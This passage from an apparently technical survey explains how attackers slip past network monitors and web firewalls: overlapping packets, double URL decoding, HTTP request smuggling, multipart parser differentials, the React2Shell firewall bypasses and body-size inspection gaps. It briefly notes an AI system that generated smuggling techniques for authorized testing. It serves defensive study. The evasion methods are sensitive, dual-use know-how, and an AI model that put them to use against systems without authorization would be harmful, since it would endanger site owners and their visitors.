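The calculation assumes that the choice at each position is independent, but often it is not. If all eight packets arrive, a machine that always keeps the older data reads "noct", and one that always keeps the newer data reads "rioe". A monitor that considered only machines that apply the same rule at every position would need to follow far fewer than 16 words.

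In *Themis* (2021), Wang, Zhu and colleagues used this kind of consistency to make parallel analysis practical for differences between Linux versions. They analyzed the TCP code of five versions released over about a decade and found nine differences that could affect a monitor. When they sent test packets to the million most popular websites, they observed both the old and the new behavior for every difference, so no single setting would have suited all the servers.

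They then modified Zeek to split its analysis only when a packet triggered one of eight known differences. They left out the ninth because the server's reply resolves it. A server runs only one version of Linux, so the monitor can discard combinations that no version would produce. In tests, the modified Zeek detected all 34 evasion strategies the researchers had collected or devised.

Among 72 million ordinary connections recorded on a Japanese backbone network, fewer than one in a thousand contained any of the ambiguities, and processing the recording took about 1% longer. When the researchers inserted ambiguities, the processing time grew roughly in proportion to their number and leveled off after six. They suggest treating any connection with more than three ambiguities as suspicious.

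This answers Paxson's objection only in part. Wang and colleagues examined only Linux. They acknowledge that their search missed overlapping data, which Windows handles differently, but they say the monitor could easily be extended to cover it. Each new version of Linux also took about a day of manual preparation. Some events remain independent from packet to packet. For example, a router may drop a packet after the monitor has seen it, and a list of Linux versions would not show which packets were dropped.

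### Detection on the endpoint and the effect of encryption

A host-based intrusion detection system runs on the machine it protects and can inspect data after the operating system has reassembled it. This removes the ambiguities in IP and TCP, because the system doesn't have to predict how the machine will interpret each packet. But the site has to install and maintain the software on every machine, whereas a network monitor can cover them all from a few points. Handley and colleagues set the option aside for that reason, since they were asking whether detection on the network could remain viable.

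As a compromise, the endpoint can share what it knows with the network monitor in real time. Paxson listed this in 2007 as a fourth approach, alongside normalization, profiling and parallel analysis, and had co-written a paper on it two years earlier. For example, a web server could report how it decoded each request, and the monitor could compare this with its own decoding. The monitor then no longer has to predict the endpoint's behavior, but it relies on the endpoint's reports, which may be false if an attacker controls the machine.

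Encryption has made the endpoint's view more important. Most web traffic now uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts data between the browser and the server. An attacker who connects to a website over TLS does not need overlapping segments to hide a request from a monitor on the way, because the monitor cannot read the request. Overlaps can still matter during connection setup, when they could corrupt the monitor's record of the server's certificate or the chosen encryption method, as Aubard and colleagues note.

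A normalizer can still rewrite the IP and TCP headers of TLS traffic, because TLS doesn't encrypt them. It can do less with QUIC, a newer protocol that replaces TCP for some web traffic and encrypts most of its own control information.

A filter can search content for attacks only where the data is readable, either on the endpoint or at a proxy in front of it that holds the keys and decrypts the traffic. Such a proxy also thoroughly normalizes the lower layers, because the server never receives the sender's fragments or overlapping segments. But the proxy and the server still parse the HTTP request separately.

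## Web application firewalls that parse requests differently from the server

A web application firewall that works as a proxy doesn't have to deal with overlapping packets, but it still parses each request with different code from the server behind it. The two programs can decode the path differently, place the end of a request at different points, or divide the body into different fields. Attackers exploited differences in decoding around 2000, and in 2005 researchers described differences in where a request ends. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on the body and found 1,207 bypasses across four of the five widely used firewalls tested.

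### Decoding a path once, twice or not at all

A web address may contain only certain characters. To include any other, the sender writes a percent sign followed by the character's number in base 16, so a space becomes `%20`. The notation also works for characters that don't need it. The letter e is number 65 in base 16, so `/menu.html` and `/m%65nu.html` are two ways of writing the same path.

Suppose a firewall has a signature for the word "menu". The block below shows the text it compares with the signature, depending on how many times it decodes the path. The third path contains `%25`, the code for the percent sign.

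```
Path as sent      Not decoded       Decoded once    Decoded twice
/menu.html        /menu.html        /menu.html      /menu.html
/m%65nu.html      /m%65nu.html      /menu.html      /menu.html
/m%2565nu.html    /m%2565nu.html    /m%65nu.html    /menu.html
```

A firewall that doesn't decode the paths finds the word only in the first. A firewall that decodes them once also finds it in the second. If the server also decodes once, as it should, the second firewall is right about all three paths, because the third leads to a different file with a percent sign in its name. But if the server mistakenly decodes twice, the third path also leads to the menu, and the firewall misses it.

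A firewall that always decoded twice would catch the third path, but if the server decodes only once, the firewall would also block legitimate requests for the other file. The right number of decodings depends on the server, just as the right rule for overlapping data depends on the operating system.

Microsoft's web server, IIS, had two decoding flaws within a year. IIS checked each path to stop visitors from reaching files outside the website's folders. According to a paper from the security certification body GIAC, the flaw from 2000 arose because IIS checked the path before decoding its Unicode characters.

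Microsoft's *Superfluous Decoding Operation Could Allow Command Execution via IIS* disclosed the other flaw on May 14, 2001. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to security flaws, explained that IIS decoded file names twice. It ran its security check after the first decoding but opened the file named by the second, which could let an attacker run commands on the server.

In both cases the same program checked the path and accessed the file, so a parser differential can occur within a single program. The general remedy is to convert the path to its canonical form, check that form, and then use it without decoding it again.

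### Two servers that divide the same data differently

HTTP/1.1 lets a sender transmit many requests in a row over one connection. Nothing marks the border between them, so the receiver has to calculate where each request ends. A Content-Length header can give the size of the body in bytes. Alternatively, a Transfer-Encoding header can indicate that the body will arrive in chunks, each preceded by its size, with a chunk of size zero at the end.

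A request with two conflicting lengths has two possible ends. In the diagram below, A is the start of the request, B is the data between the two ends, and C is whatever arrives next on the same connection.

```
Data in order of arrival        A      B      C
As the proxy divides it       [ A      B ]  [ C ]
As the server divides it      [ A ]  [ B      C ]
```

The proxy treats B as the body of the first request, while the server treats it as the start of a new request. Request smuggling exploits this disagreement. If the proxy is a web application firewall, it checks B only as a body, if at all. If C comes from another visitor, the server joins that visitor's request to the attacker's data.

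*HTTP Request Smuggling* (Linhart, Klein and colleagues, 2005) described the technique and listed many vulnerable pairs of products. In one pair, both products belonged to Sun's SunONE family. When a request had two conflicting Content-Length headers, the web server used the first and the proxy used the second. An attacker could use this to make the proxy store the wrong page for an address and serve it to everyone who requested that address.

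They also got a request past a Check Point firewall that protected a version of IIS. This version stopped reading certain long bodies after 48 kilobytes and treated the rest as a new request. The firewall followed the stated length, as the standard required, so it missed the smuggled request. A filter that follows the standard can therefore fail if the server behind it does not.

SANS's *HTTP Request Smuggling* compares the technique to sneaking traffic past a firewall in overlapping fragments. Overlapping fragments leave the monitor and the endpoint with different text, but in request smuggling both can have the same bytes and differ only in where they divide them into requests.

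### Request smuggling from 2019 to 2026

Security researchers mostly ignored request smuggling for years after 2005. James Kettle, research director of the security-testing software company PortSwigger, revived interest in it with his 2019 paper, *HTTP Desync Attacks*. He wrote that the technique had a reputation for being difficult and for harming bystanders. By 2019, many websites used load balancers and content delivery networks, groups of servers that store copies of a site's pages closer to its visitors. These front servers often send requests from many visitors to the back server over one shared connection, so data left over from an attacker's request can affect another visitor's request.

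By then, many servers rejected requests with two Content-Length headers. Few rejected requests with both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header, because the standard at the time implicitly allowed the combination by requiring servers to ignore the Content-Length. If a sender formatted the Transfer-Encoding header slightly irregularly, one server might recognize it while the other used the Content-Length.

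Kettle used this to replace a script on PayPal's login page with one that could have captured the passwords of people using Safari or Internet Explorer. PayPal configured its content delivery network, Akamai, to reject requests with the chunked Transfer-Encoding header. Weeks later, Kettle regained control of the page by writing the header in another irregular way, which Akamai did not recognize. PayPal then applied a more robust fix.

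Six years later, Kettle's *HTTP/1.1 must die* argued that most of the defenses since 2019 had hidden the problem without solving it. Firewalls had begun to block the requests that testers used to find it, so a vulnerable website could appear safe. Cloudflare took a few hours to patch a flaw inside its network that had exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover. Kettle and collaborators also found around ten vulnerable websites, many of which used the same cloud-based web application firewall. A firewall adds another parser to the path, and this one appears to have made some sites easier to attack.

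*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) presents an AI system that invents and tests smuggling techniques. The system split 138 internet standards into 15,000 short fragments, used them as inspiration for 30,000 different test requests, and tried these on 30,000 websites whose owners had authorized testing. About 700 of the sites (roughly 2%) were vulnerable. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) traces the breaches to widely used products, including Apache Traffic Server and Citrix NetScaler.

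The system also suggested a cause that Kettle had not known about. Some servers use the same code to parse requests and responses, so a rule that applies only to responses under the standard can change how such a server reads a request. One technique based on such a rule worked on more than 200 of the websites.

PortSwigger sells security tools and benefits from attention to this problem, but the vendors' patches and the rewards they paid support its findings. The 2026 results also suggest that attackers will need less expertise to find differences in how parsers read requests. A program can try tens of thousands of irregularities, which weakens a defense that depends on nobody noticing a rare one.

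### Rejecting ambiguous requests

A server can refuse any request that has more than one possible end. In June 2021, the web server nginx began to reject requests with both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header. In the note accompanying the change, *Disabled requests with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding*, Dounin (2021) reasoned that the standard forbids clients to send such requests and that they are unlikely to occur in practice except in attacks. The rule would therefore block almost no legitimate traffic.

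The standard is more lenient and lets a server either reject such a request or process it using the Transfer-Encoding header alone, though the server must close the connection afterward. Nottingham (2021) told the HTTP working group that researchers appeared to have found a smuggling vulnerability that could occur even in servers that followed the specification closely. The group was considering whether to require rejection, but the current text still only advises servers to treat the combination as an error.

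A front server can also rewrite an ambiguous request before forwarding it, as the 2001 normalizer did with packets. In 2019, Kettle preferred rewriting to rejecting at the front server because it was less likely to affect legitimate visitors. A back server can't know which reading the front server used, so it has to reject the request instead and close the connection.

Both measures work only if the server detects the ambiguity. PayPal's first fix failed because Akamai did not recognize the irregular header as a Transfer-Encoding header. A list of known irregular spellings, like any denylist, misses those that aren't on it, and Kettle reported in 2025 that attackers could easily bypass defenses based on such patterns.

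Strictly checking every header would be more reliable, but vendors worry about blocking old software that sends malformed requests. When Kettle reported that Amazon's load balancer and IIS interpreted some malformed headers differently, Amazon already knew, but had decided to keep the default because changing it would break compatibility with very old clients. Customers who want the protection have to change two settings.

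New gaps still appear. A September 2026 vulnerability record in the GCVE (2026) database describes a server library that accepted malformed line breaks in chunked data. Another server that interpreted the malformed chunks differently could let a smuggled request through.

Linhart and colleagues concluded in 2005 that the only complete solution was for every device to parse HTTP in the same strict way, which they did not expect to happen soon. Buying all the devices from one vendor isn't enough. The SunONE pair parsed requests differently, and Kettle found a website where two layers of Akamai servers did too.

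### Moving to a protocol with explicit lengths

HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol, divides each message into frames. Every frame starts with a fixed-size header that contains the frame's length and the number of the request it belongs to, so receivers have much less to calculate. Kettle argues that this removes the ambiguity about a message's length. Programs that implement HTTP/2 still have bugs, but a small bug is much less likely to cause part of one visitor's request to be read as part of another's.

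Defenders of HTTP/1.1 reply that it is simpler than HTTP/2 and that its implementations have had longer to mature. Kettle accepts that HTTP/2 is more complex overall but says HTTP/1.1 stops being simple when someone builds a proxy for it. The proxy must handle several ways of stating a message's length, responses that may arrive before the request is complete, and methods with special rules for the response body. The safety of the chain of servers depends on every server combining these rules in the same way.

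HTTP/2 helps only if it runs between the front server and the back server. Many front servers accept HTTP/2 from browsers but translate the requests into HTTP/1.1 before forwarding them. This can be more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the HTTP/2 length is another value that can conflict with the others. *MAD Bugs*, a report by the security company Calif (2026), describes a translation flaw in Vinyl Cache, known until 2026 as Varnish Cache, that let an attacker smuggle requests to the server behind it.

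Website owners can't always avoid translating HTTP/2 requests into HTTP/1. In August 2025, HAProxy, Google Cloud and several other products could use HTTP/2 to reach the back server, but nginx, Akamai, Fastly and Amazon's CloudFront could not. Cloudflare offered it but still used HTTP/1 inside its own network. Owners who cannot switch can turn off connection sharing between the front and back servers, so that each request gets its own connection. This prevents leftover data from one request from reaching another visitor, but opening the extra connections takes time.

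MCP messages to remote tool servers also travel over HTTP, so the protocol between a gateway and a tool server matters for tool calls. But explicit lengths only establish where a body ends. The firewall and the application still parse the body separately to determine which fields it contains.

### How Akhavani and colleagues searched for bypasses

Their study covered three common formats for the body of a request: JSON, XML, and multipart/form-data. JSON and XML are general formats for structured data. JSON also carries most tool calls, and XML marks each field with a pair of tags. Browsers use multipart/form-data for forms with file uploads. The sender chooses a piece of text as a boundary, announces it in a header, and places it between the parts of the body.

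Akhavani and colleagues started with simple attacks that all the firewalls blocked when the request was well formed. A fuzzer, a program that generates many variations of an input, then changed the headers, the field names and the characters that separate fields, but left the attack text unchanged. The firewalls already had rules that covered the attacks, so when a request got through, the cause was more likely to be the firewall misreading the request than a gap in its rules.

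They built small test applications with seven common web frameworks, including Express, Flask, Laravel and Spring Boot, and placed them behind the firewalls. Each application parsed the request body with the framework's own parser or a popular add-on, then searched the resulting fields for the attack text. A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the application recovered the attack intact.

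The condition about the application greatly reduced the number of bypasses counted. Without it, more than half of the altered requests would have counted, because most of the firewalls let through malformed requests that they could not parse. Many of these requests are harmless because frameworks often reject them. But a firewall that fails open in this way relies on the framework's parser being at least as strict as its own.

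### What the tests found

The fuzzer sent 373,670 requests. Akhavani and colleagues then reduced each bypass to only the changes it needed. They counted 1,207 unique bypasses and sorted them into 24 classes by the part of the request that had changed.

| Body format | Unique bypasses | Classes | Firewalls that supported the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 557 | 5 | All five |
| Multipart | 351 | 12 | All five |
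| XML | 299 | 7 | Cloudflare and ModSecurity |

The researchers bypassed four of the firewalls: Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor, and ModSecurity, an open-source firewall that they ran on nginx. The study's abstract also lists Amazon's AWS WAF as bypassed, but the results table and discussion report no successful bypass. All seven frameworks accepted at least one request that a firewall had parsed incorrectly.

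The 24 classes are a better measure of how many kinds of disagreement the study found than the total of 1,207 bypasses. Two bypasses counted separately can differ only in which stray character the fuzzer inserted at the same place, and the total covers different pairs of firewalls and frameworks.

Some classes involve the header that declares the body's format. If this header is missing or damaged, the firewall may not apply its JSON rules even though the framework still parses the body as JSON. Other classes involve stray characters around field names or XML content outside its expected place.

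Firewalls and frameworks could disagree about the boundary that separates the fields in a multipart body. An old extension to the standard lets a sender split a header value, such as the boundary, into several pieces. A framework that supports the extension joins the pieces, but a firewall that ignores it may use a different boundary. The firewall then finds only harmless fields in the same body where the framework finds the attack. Overlapping packets cause a similar mismatch when two programs apply different rules to them.

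The researchers used default settings, and they argue that the choice of rules had little effect because the firewalls misread the requests before applying any rules. However, Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses and was replacing the tested rule set with a newer one that, according to the study, addresses them. Rules can therefore help, perhaps by blocking bodies that look malformed. Google paid a reward, Cloudflare was working on a fix, and ModSecurity acknowledged the reports.

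Akhavani and colleagues take the result for AWS WAF as evidence that a firewall with a careful parser can avoid these bypasses. The result is encouraging but covers only two formats and the variations this fuzzer produced. Amazon's load balancer also interpreted malformed headers differently from IIS, so a firewall that handles request bodies correctly may still be vulnerable to bypasses in other parts of the request.

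### Websites that accept more than one format

An attacker can send a request in a format that the website's own forms never use. Most simple web forms send their fields in URL encoding, as a single line of names and values. If the application also accepts multipart bodies, an attacker can send the same fields in that format and try the multipart bypasses.

To find out how common this is, Akhavani and colleagues collected 100 "forgot password" pages from popular websites. They submitted a nonexistent email address on each page they could use and recorded the format of the request. More than two-thirds of the sites used URL encoding, about a quarter used JSON, and two used multipart. They then converted the URL-encoded requests to multipart and resent them. More than 90% of the websites returned the same response to both versions.

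The result is plausible, since many frameworks parse both formats automatically, but the sample was small. The researchers had to exclude about half of the 100 pages for reasons such as language or a CAPTCHA, and the 90% figure seems to rest on about 35 websites. The true share may also be lower, because some "forgot password" pages show the same message for any address. Their responses could match even if the application had not read the multipart field.

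Developers can remove much of this exposure with an allowlist that accepts only the format each page needs. This is practical because a page usually needs only one. Without the allowlist, the firewall has to parse every format the framework accepts, including some the developers may not know about.

### A normalizer for multipart bodies

To fix this, Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer, a proxy that sits in front of the firewall. Internet standards often define a message format with a formal grammar, a set of rules that specifies exactly which sequences of characters are valid. The researchers generated a strict parser from the grammar for multipart bodies instead of writing one by hand.

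The parser converts an incoming body into a data structure that can hold only the parts a multipart message needs, which excludes deprecated features and optional extras. If the body breaks the grammar or depends on a deprecated feature, HTTP-Normalizer rejects the request. Otherwise, it writes a new body from the structure, with standard spacing and capitalization, and forwards it. The new body cannot be malformed, because the structure cannot represent a malformed message.

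The researchers tested HTTP-Normalizer with 63 bypasses drawn from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked because it could now detect attacks that its rules already covered. It also accepted every valid multipart body in a set taken from the test suites of three software projects.

These results support the method, but they don't show that it is ready for general use. HTTP-Normalizer handles only multipart bodies, which accounted for 29% of the bypasses. The researchers did not optimize its speed or test it on ordinary traffic, so nobody knows how many legitimate but slightly malformed requests it would reject. That number matters because vendors say they aren't stricter mainly for fear of blocking old clients.

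### Recognizing the whole input before using it

HTTP-Normalizer follows a principle from language-theoretic security (LangSec), an approach to software design that Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus developed around 2011. Bratus also co-wrote the 2025 study. LangSec treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language defined by a grammar. A single component, the recognizer, should check the whole input against this grammar before any other code acts on it. Many programs instead scatter their checks through the code and act on one part of a message before checking the rest.

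For the simplest kinds of grammar, a program can always determine whether two grammars describe exactly the same set of messages, but for more expressive kinds, no program can do this in every case. If a format needs a more expressive grammar, engineers may have no general way to confirm that a firewall and a server accept the same inputs. Testing can find disagreements, as the fuzzer did, but it can't prove that none remain. LangSec therefore advises designers to keep formats simple and to generate parsers from the grammar.

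This advice conflicts with the old internet engineering rule that programs should be strict in what they send and liberal in what they accept. A program that accepts malformed input can communicate with more programs, but two programs rarely tolerate the same mistakes or repair them in the same way, and attackers exploit the differences.

Three of the five JSON classes involve text that JSON's grammar forbids, such as stray characters next to a field name. A firewall that used full recognition to reject every body with invalid JSON would have blocked these requests, however the framework parsed them. The other two classes involve the header that declares the format, so a JSON recognizer would help only if the firewall applied it to those requests. The firewall would also need to reject bodies that have no recognizable format.

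However, the protocols websites use are not simple. Each boundary in a multipart body must match text that the sender chose earlier, which the simple kinds of grammar cannot express in general. These grammars also cannot express a number of any size followed by that many bytes, so even explicit lengths need extra code outside the grammar. HTTP has also accumulated optional features over decades, and websites can't drop all of them without losing some visitors. Even the standards are an imperfect guide, since Kettle's AI system found its techniques by reading them.

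A recognizer does not have to accept the whole protocol, though. HTTP-Normalizer accepts only a subset of multipart messages, and an application can reject any format it does not need. This is easiest when one organization controls both the sender and the receiver, because it can fix a client that the stricter rules would block. The operator of a public website does not control visitors' software, so they have to weigh each restriction against the requests it would block.

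Full recognition also guarantees only that a message has the right form, so two programs can still interpret a valid message differently. The date in the earlier calendar example, 12/08/2026, would fit a grammar for dates but have two meanings. To prevent this, the format's designers also have to give every valid message only one meaning.

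## The firewall response to the React2Shell flaw in December 2025

React is a widely used JavaScript library for building websites, and the hosting company Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework built on it. On December 3, 2025, the React team (2025) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-55182, which its finders called React2Shell. It let anyone on the internet run code of their choice on a vulnerable server with a single HTTP request, without logging in. Hosting companies and firewall vendors filtered incoming requests to block the attack on websites whose owners had not yet installed a patch.

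The flaw was in code that turns a browser's request into a function call on the server, much as a tool server turns JSON into an action. The firewalls had to detect a harmful call from the text of the request, before the server decoded it.

### Filtering before the disclosure

Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Meta on November 29. The React team had a fix two days later but published it only on December 3, after working with hosting companies on temporary protections. Cloudflare (2025) turned on its firewall rules on the afternoon of December 2 and saw no attempted attack before the disclosure, but it still urged customers to update React immediately. AWS described a firewall rule customers could add as an interim measure. The React team warned website owners not to depend on such protections.

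The head start was short. Sylvie, Davidson's research partner, recalls on sylvie.fyi that another researcher published a working attack about 30 hours after the disclosure. Sylvie suspects that Amazon's published firewall rules sped this up, because people who worked with that researcher said the rules had given them a big clue. This account is secondhand but plausible, since a signature that a vendor publishes for customers to copy also gives attackers a partial description of the attack it detects.

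Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* counted 582 million matches for its two main rules between December 3 and December 11. Many came from scanning tools, including ones that security companies use, so this is not a count of serious attacks. Some attacks succeeded, and by mid-December the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 60 affected organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*.

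### Vercel's bounty

Vercel's firewall also had rules against React2Shell before the disclosure. On December 5, the company began offering $50,000 for every unique technique that got past them. It reasoned that people would probe the firewall anyway and that a high reward would encourage them to report what they found instead of selling it.

According to Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*, 116 researchers submitted 156 reports. Vercel validated 38 of these and paid for 20 unique techniques. For each technique, its engineers reproduced the bypass, turned it into an automated test, changed the firewall rules and deployed them worldwide. They made 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and their average response time fell from two hours to 30 minutes.

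Sylvie counts 23 paid bypasses, compared with Vercel's 20, and says five of them came from Sylvie and Davidson. The payments don't settle which number is right. Twenty rewards of $50,000 come to exactly $1 million, but Vercel also writes that it paid "over $1 million", which would fit a higher count. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) lists a $25,000 reward for less serious bypasses, so 23 payments could also total $1 million. Vercel ran the program and could see every report, so its figure is better supported, but the discrepancy remains unexplained.

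Either number is a minimum. Most reports arrived in the first 24 hours, and later ones were fewer and used increasingly sophisticated techniques. The slowdown suggests that the researchers were running out of easy bypasses, but it does not show that they had found them all. Sylvie and Davidson concentrated on React's own data format, which they knew better than most of their competitors did. Sylvie later thought they could have found a few more bypasses early on by trying common firewall weaknesses.

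Vercel designed its rules with the React team before the disclosure, and it knew both the attack and the framework unusually well. At least 20 techniques still got past those rules or the updated versions.

### What the bypasses had in common

Sylvie and Vercel describe five of the techniques in general terms. One was a parser differential like those Akhavani and colleagues had found in web firewalls. The firewall's pattern depended on a detail that JavaScript ignored.

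Davidson and Sylvie found a way to make React decode the same text repeatedly, so if a firewall removed a fixed number of layers of encoding, an attacker could add one more. Vercel responded by decoding until nothing was left to decode. As with web addresses, a firewall that decodes more times than the server does may block harmless requests.

The remaining two techniques made the server assemble forbidden text from harmless parts. More decoding cannot reveal this text, because it is not in the request at any layer and appears only when the server carries out the steps that the request describes. The firewall could run those steps itself, but that would mean executing the attack, so Vercel had to look for signs of an earlier step instead.

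These two techniques are hard to classify as either a misreading or a gap in the policy, because that distinction assumes the endpoint reads a message before acting on it. React's decoder did some of the acting while it was still reading, so the data format worked a little like a programming language. A filter for such a format has to predict what a program will do from its text, which is much harder than finding the fields in a form.

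### A second layer inside the application

Vercel also added a protection that worked without recognizing the attack. React2Shell depended on a JavaScript feature that turns text into running code. Vercel changed the software that runs its customers' applications so that it disabled this feature while React was processing a request. The attack then failed at that step, however the attacker disguised the request.

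This was practical because legitimate applications did not need the feature at that point. Vercel expected this and ran a trial to check, and it saw no application use the feature.

Deno, another hosting company, had introduced a protection of this kind on December 2 and shared details with Vercel. Applications on Cloudflare's own hosting service, Workers, were never exposed, which Sylvie attributes to Workers lacking the same JavaScript feature.

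The layer covered 96% of Vercel's traffic by the time the company described it. Reaching that coverage took considerable work because many customers still had old versions of their sites running. In a post on X, the Vercel engineer jrsyo described building a system to replace the underlying software for a vast number of them.

The layer also recorded every attack it stopped and alerted Vercel's security team. Requests reached it only after passing the firewall, so each alert revealed a bypass that had worked against a real website. A firewall's own logs cannot reveal these bypasses, because they don't show which of the requests it let through were attacks.

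### Was the filter effective?

Vercel cites these records as evidence that its firewall was "highly effective" against React2Shell. The firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts against sites running vulnerable versions of Next.js. But in the same article, Vercel writes that platform protections "only buy time".

Both statements can be true because most attackers send a published attack, perhaps with small changes, to as many sites as they can. A firewall that recognizes the common versions stops nearly all of this traffic. A skilled attacker targeting a particular site needs only one technique that works, and the bounty showed that skilled people could find one within hours or days.

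The evidence for the first statement has gaps. Vercel does not report how many alerts the second layer produced or when it took effect. The records can't cover attacks from before the layer took effect, or attacks on the 4% of traffic outside it. On December 4, Sylvie tested a site hosted by Vercel and found the attack worked once it got past the firewall, although Vercel's staff had said another protection was in place. Vercel also sells the firewall, so it has an interest in a favorable result.

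Vercel's advice to customers was more cautious than its later article. On December 6, it strongly encouraged anyone whose site had been online and unpatched on December 4 to replace the site's passwords and keys. Vercel probably would not have asked for this if it had been sure that its firewall had stopped every attack. Its bulletin also says that firewall rules cannot guarantee protection and that upgrading is the only complete fix.

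### Requests longer than the firewall reads

Sylvie's first way past Cloudflare's firewall was to put the attack, undisguised, late in a long request. A firewall has to hold a request's body in memory while searching it, so vendors limit how much it reads. Cloudflare inspected at most 128 KB, while Next.js accepted 1 MB by default, so the server could receive an attack in a part of the request that the firewall had not searched.

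Cloudflare still documents this behavior. When a request body exceeds the limit, the firewall searches a shortened copy and marks it as truncated, but the website's server receives the whole body. The firewall therefore fails open for the rest of the body, even though nothing has crashed.

Among the requests that matched Cloudflare's React2Shell rules, three-quarters were no larger than 818 bytes and 99% were no larger than 66.5 KB. These small sizes don't show that attackers rarely hid the attack beyond the inspected part of a request, because such a request would not have matched the rules and Cloudflare would not have counted it.

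Sylvie wrote up the bypass on the night of the disclosure, and Davidson passed the report on to Cloudflare. Soon afterward, Cloudflare began raising its limit to 1 MB to match the default in Next.js. Cloudflare publicly cited that default but did not mention the report, so it is unclear whether the report prompted the change.

### How the change led to an outage

Cloudflare (2025) traced the December 5 outage to a second change that engineers made during the rollout. The larger limit did not cause it directly.

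The engineers were introducing the new limit gradually when they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle it. The tool did not affect customers and nobody needed it at the time, so they turned it off through a configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout.

The tool used one set of rules to start another set, which contained the rules under test. Cloudflare had an emergency switch for disabling rules, but had never used it on a rule that started another set. The switch correctly skipped the test rules, but the next piece of code still tried to read their results and crashed. Every affected website then answered almost every request with an error message.

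The outage began at 08:47 UTC. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes later, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. Service returned at 09:12, 25 minutes after the outage began. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. They all used both an older version of its proxy and its main set of firewall rules.

The bug had existed for many years. The error did not occur in Cloudflare's newer proxy, which was already written in Rust, a language with stricter checks. Even on the old proxy, a gradual rollout would probably have limited the damage, since engineers could have stopped it after the first servers failed.

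Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains why the company did not roll the change out gradually. Cloudflare released new software first to its employees and then to a growing share of its customers, and reversed the release automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these steps so that Cloudflare could respond to threats quickly. A different configuration change had caused an outage of more than two hours on November 18, and Cloudflare was still working on the remedy when the second outage happened. It later concluded that near-instant deployment is rarely necessary.

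By 2026, Cloudflare had introduced gradual rollouts for configuration changes in the products that process customer traffic. A component that receives settings it cannot use now also keeps the last settings that worked, if it can. Otherwise it fails open or closed, depending on whether Cloudflare considers reduced service better than none. Keeping the old settings is the safest option for a firewall, because the website stays online and the existing rules still apply. But if the failed update contained the rule against a new flaw, the old settings don't protect against that flaw.

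### Coverage, cost and availability

The higher limit did not last on most plans. Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* said the firewall would inspect up to 1 MB for every customer. *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) then announced that Cloudflare had reversed this for paying customers because the firewall had begun to block many more legitimate requests. The table compares the resulting limits with similar ones in AWS's firewall.

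| Firewall and service | Part of the body it inspects |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare, free plan | Up to 1 MB |
| Cloudflare, Professional and Business plans | Up to 8 KB by default |
| Cloudflare, Enterprise plan | Up to 128 KB |
| AWS, in front of its load balancer | First 8 KB |
| AWS, in front of its content delivery network or its gateway for agent tools | First 16 KB, adjustable to 64 KB |

Cloudflare's free customers now have the most coverage. The company says this is because false alarms did not increase on free plans. Free sites use a separate set of rules, which probably explains the difference. Paying customers can ask for the 1 MB limit.

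Searching a longer text causes more false alarms because every pattern has more chances to match by accident. For a 1 MB request on the Business plan, the firewall went from searching 8 KB to searching the full 1 MB, 128 times as much. The people who wrote the rules had presumably tuned them for the shorter text.

Inspecting more of each request also takes more memory. If 10,000 requests of 1 MB arrive at once, a firewall that holds 128 KB of each needs about 1.3 GB, while one that holds all of them needs 10 GB. An attacker could deliberately send long requests to use up that memory, much as an attacker could have overloaded the passive monitors of 1998 with incomplete sets of packet fragments. AWS passes on some of the cost by charging extra to inspect bodies larger than 16 KB.

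A website owner can avoid the gap without inspecting more of each request by blocking any request longer than the firewall's inspection limit. AWS offers this option, but by default, rules created outside its web console inspect only the part of a request within the limit. Blocking all long requests breaks file uploads and large forms, so AWS suggests first allowing the specific requests that need to be long, if possible, and then blocking all others above the limit. The firewall still cannot fully inspect the allowed requests, but the owner knows which ones they are.

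### Emergency filtering after React2Shell

React2Shell was unusually well suited to emergency filtering, because the known attacks all needed an operation that legitimate requests did not use. Attacks on many later flaws had no such distinguishing feature. In May 2026, the React team and Vercel disclosed a group of flaws that let attackers skip access checks, overload servers or tamper with stored pages. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) assessed whether its firewall could block each of them.

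| Cloudflare's assessment | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Existing rules already covered it | 1 |
| Still investigating whether a safe rule was possible | 2 |
| Customers could write their own rule, but a rule for everyone might break applications | 5 |
| No safe rule possible | 4 |

Vercel added no firewall rules for the same release and wrote that a firewall could not reliably block these attacks. Customers had to patch without the extra time that filtering had given them in December.

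Hosting companies can sometimes remove the dangerous operation instead of filtering its inputs. In August 2026, Next.js disclosed a flaw in how it processed AVIF images that could let an attacker run code on the server. Vercel stopped optimizing AVIF images and delivered them unchanged, so it did not need a filter to tell harmful images from harmless ones. Customers on its platform lost the optimization but did not have to do anything.

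Where that isn't possible, vendors still use emergency rules. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* from October 2026 say that its firewall blocks known attacks on new flaws in PHP and Node.js, two widely used systems for running websites, but that this does not replace patching. On November 18, 2026, Cloudflare released six emergency rules for a flaw called Java4Shell. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that they only log matching requests by default, because false alarms could block honest visitors. The rules cannot stop an attack until a customer switches them to blocking.

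## Monitoring sequences of actions, from system calls to tool calls

Vercel's second layer restricted the server's actions instead of filtering requests. Host-based intrusion detection systems have monitored programs' actions since the 1990s. They sit between a program and the operating system, much as a guard sits between an agent and its tools.

### System calls

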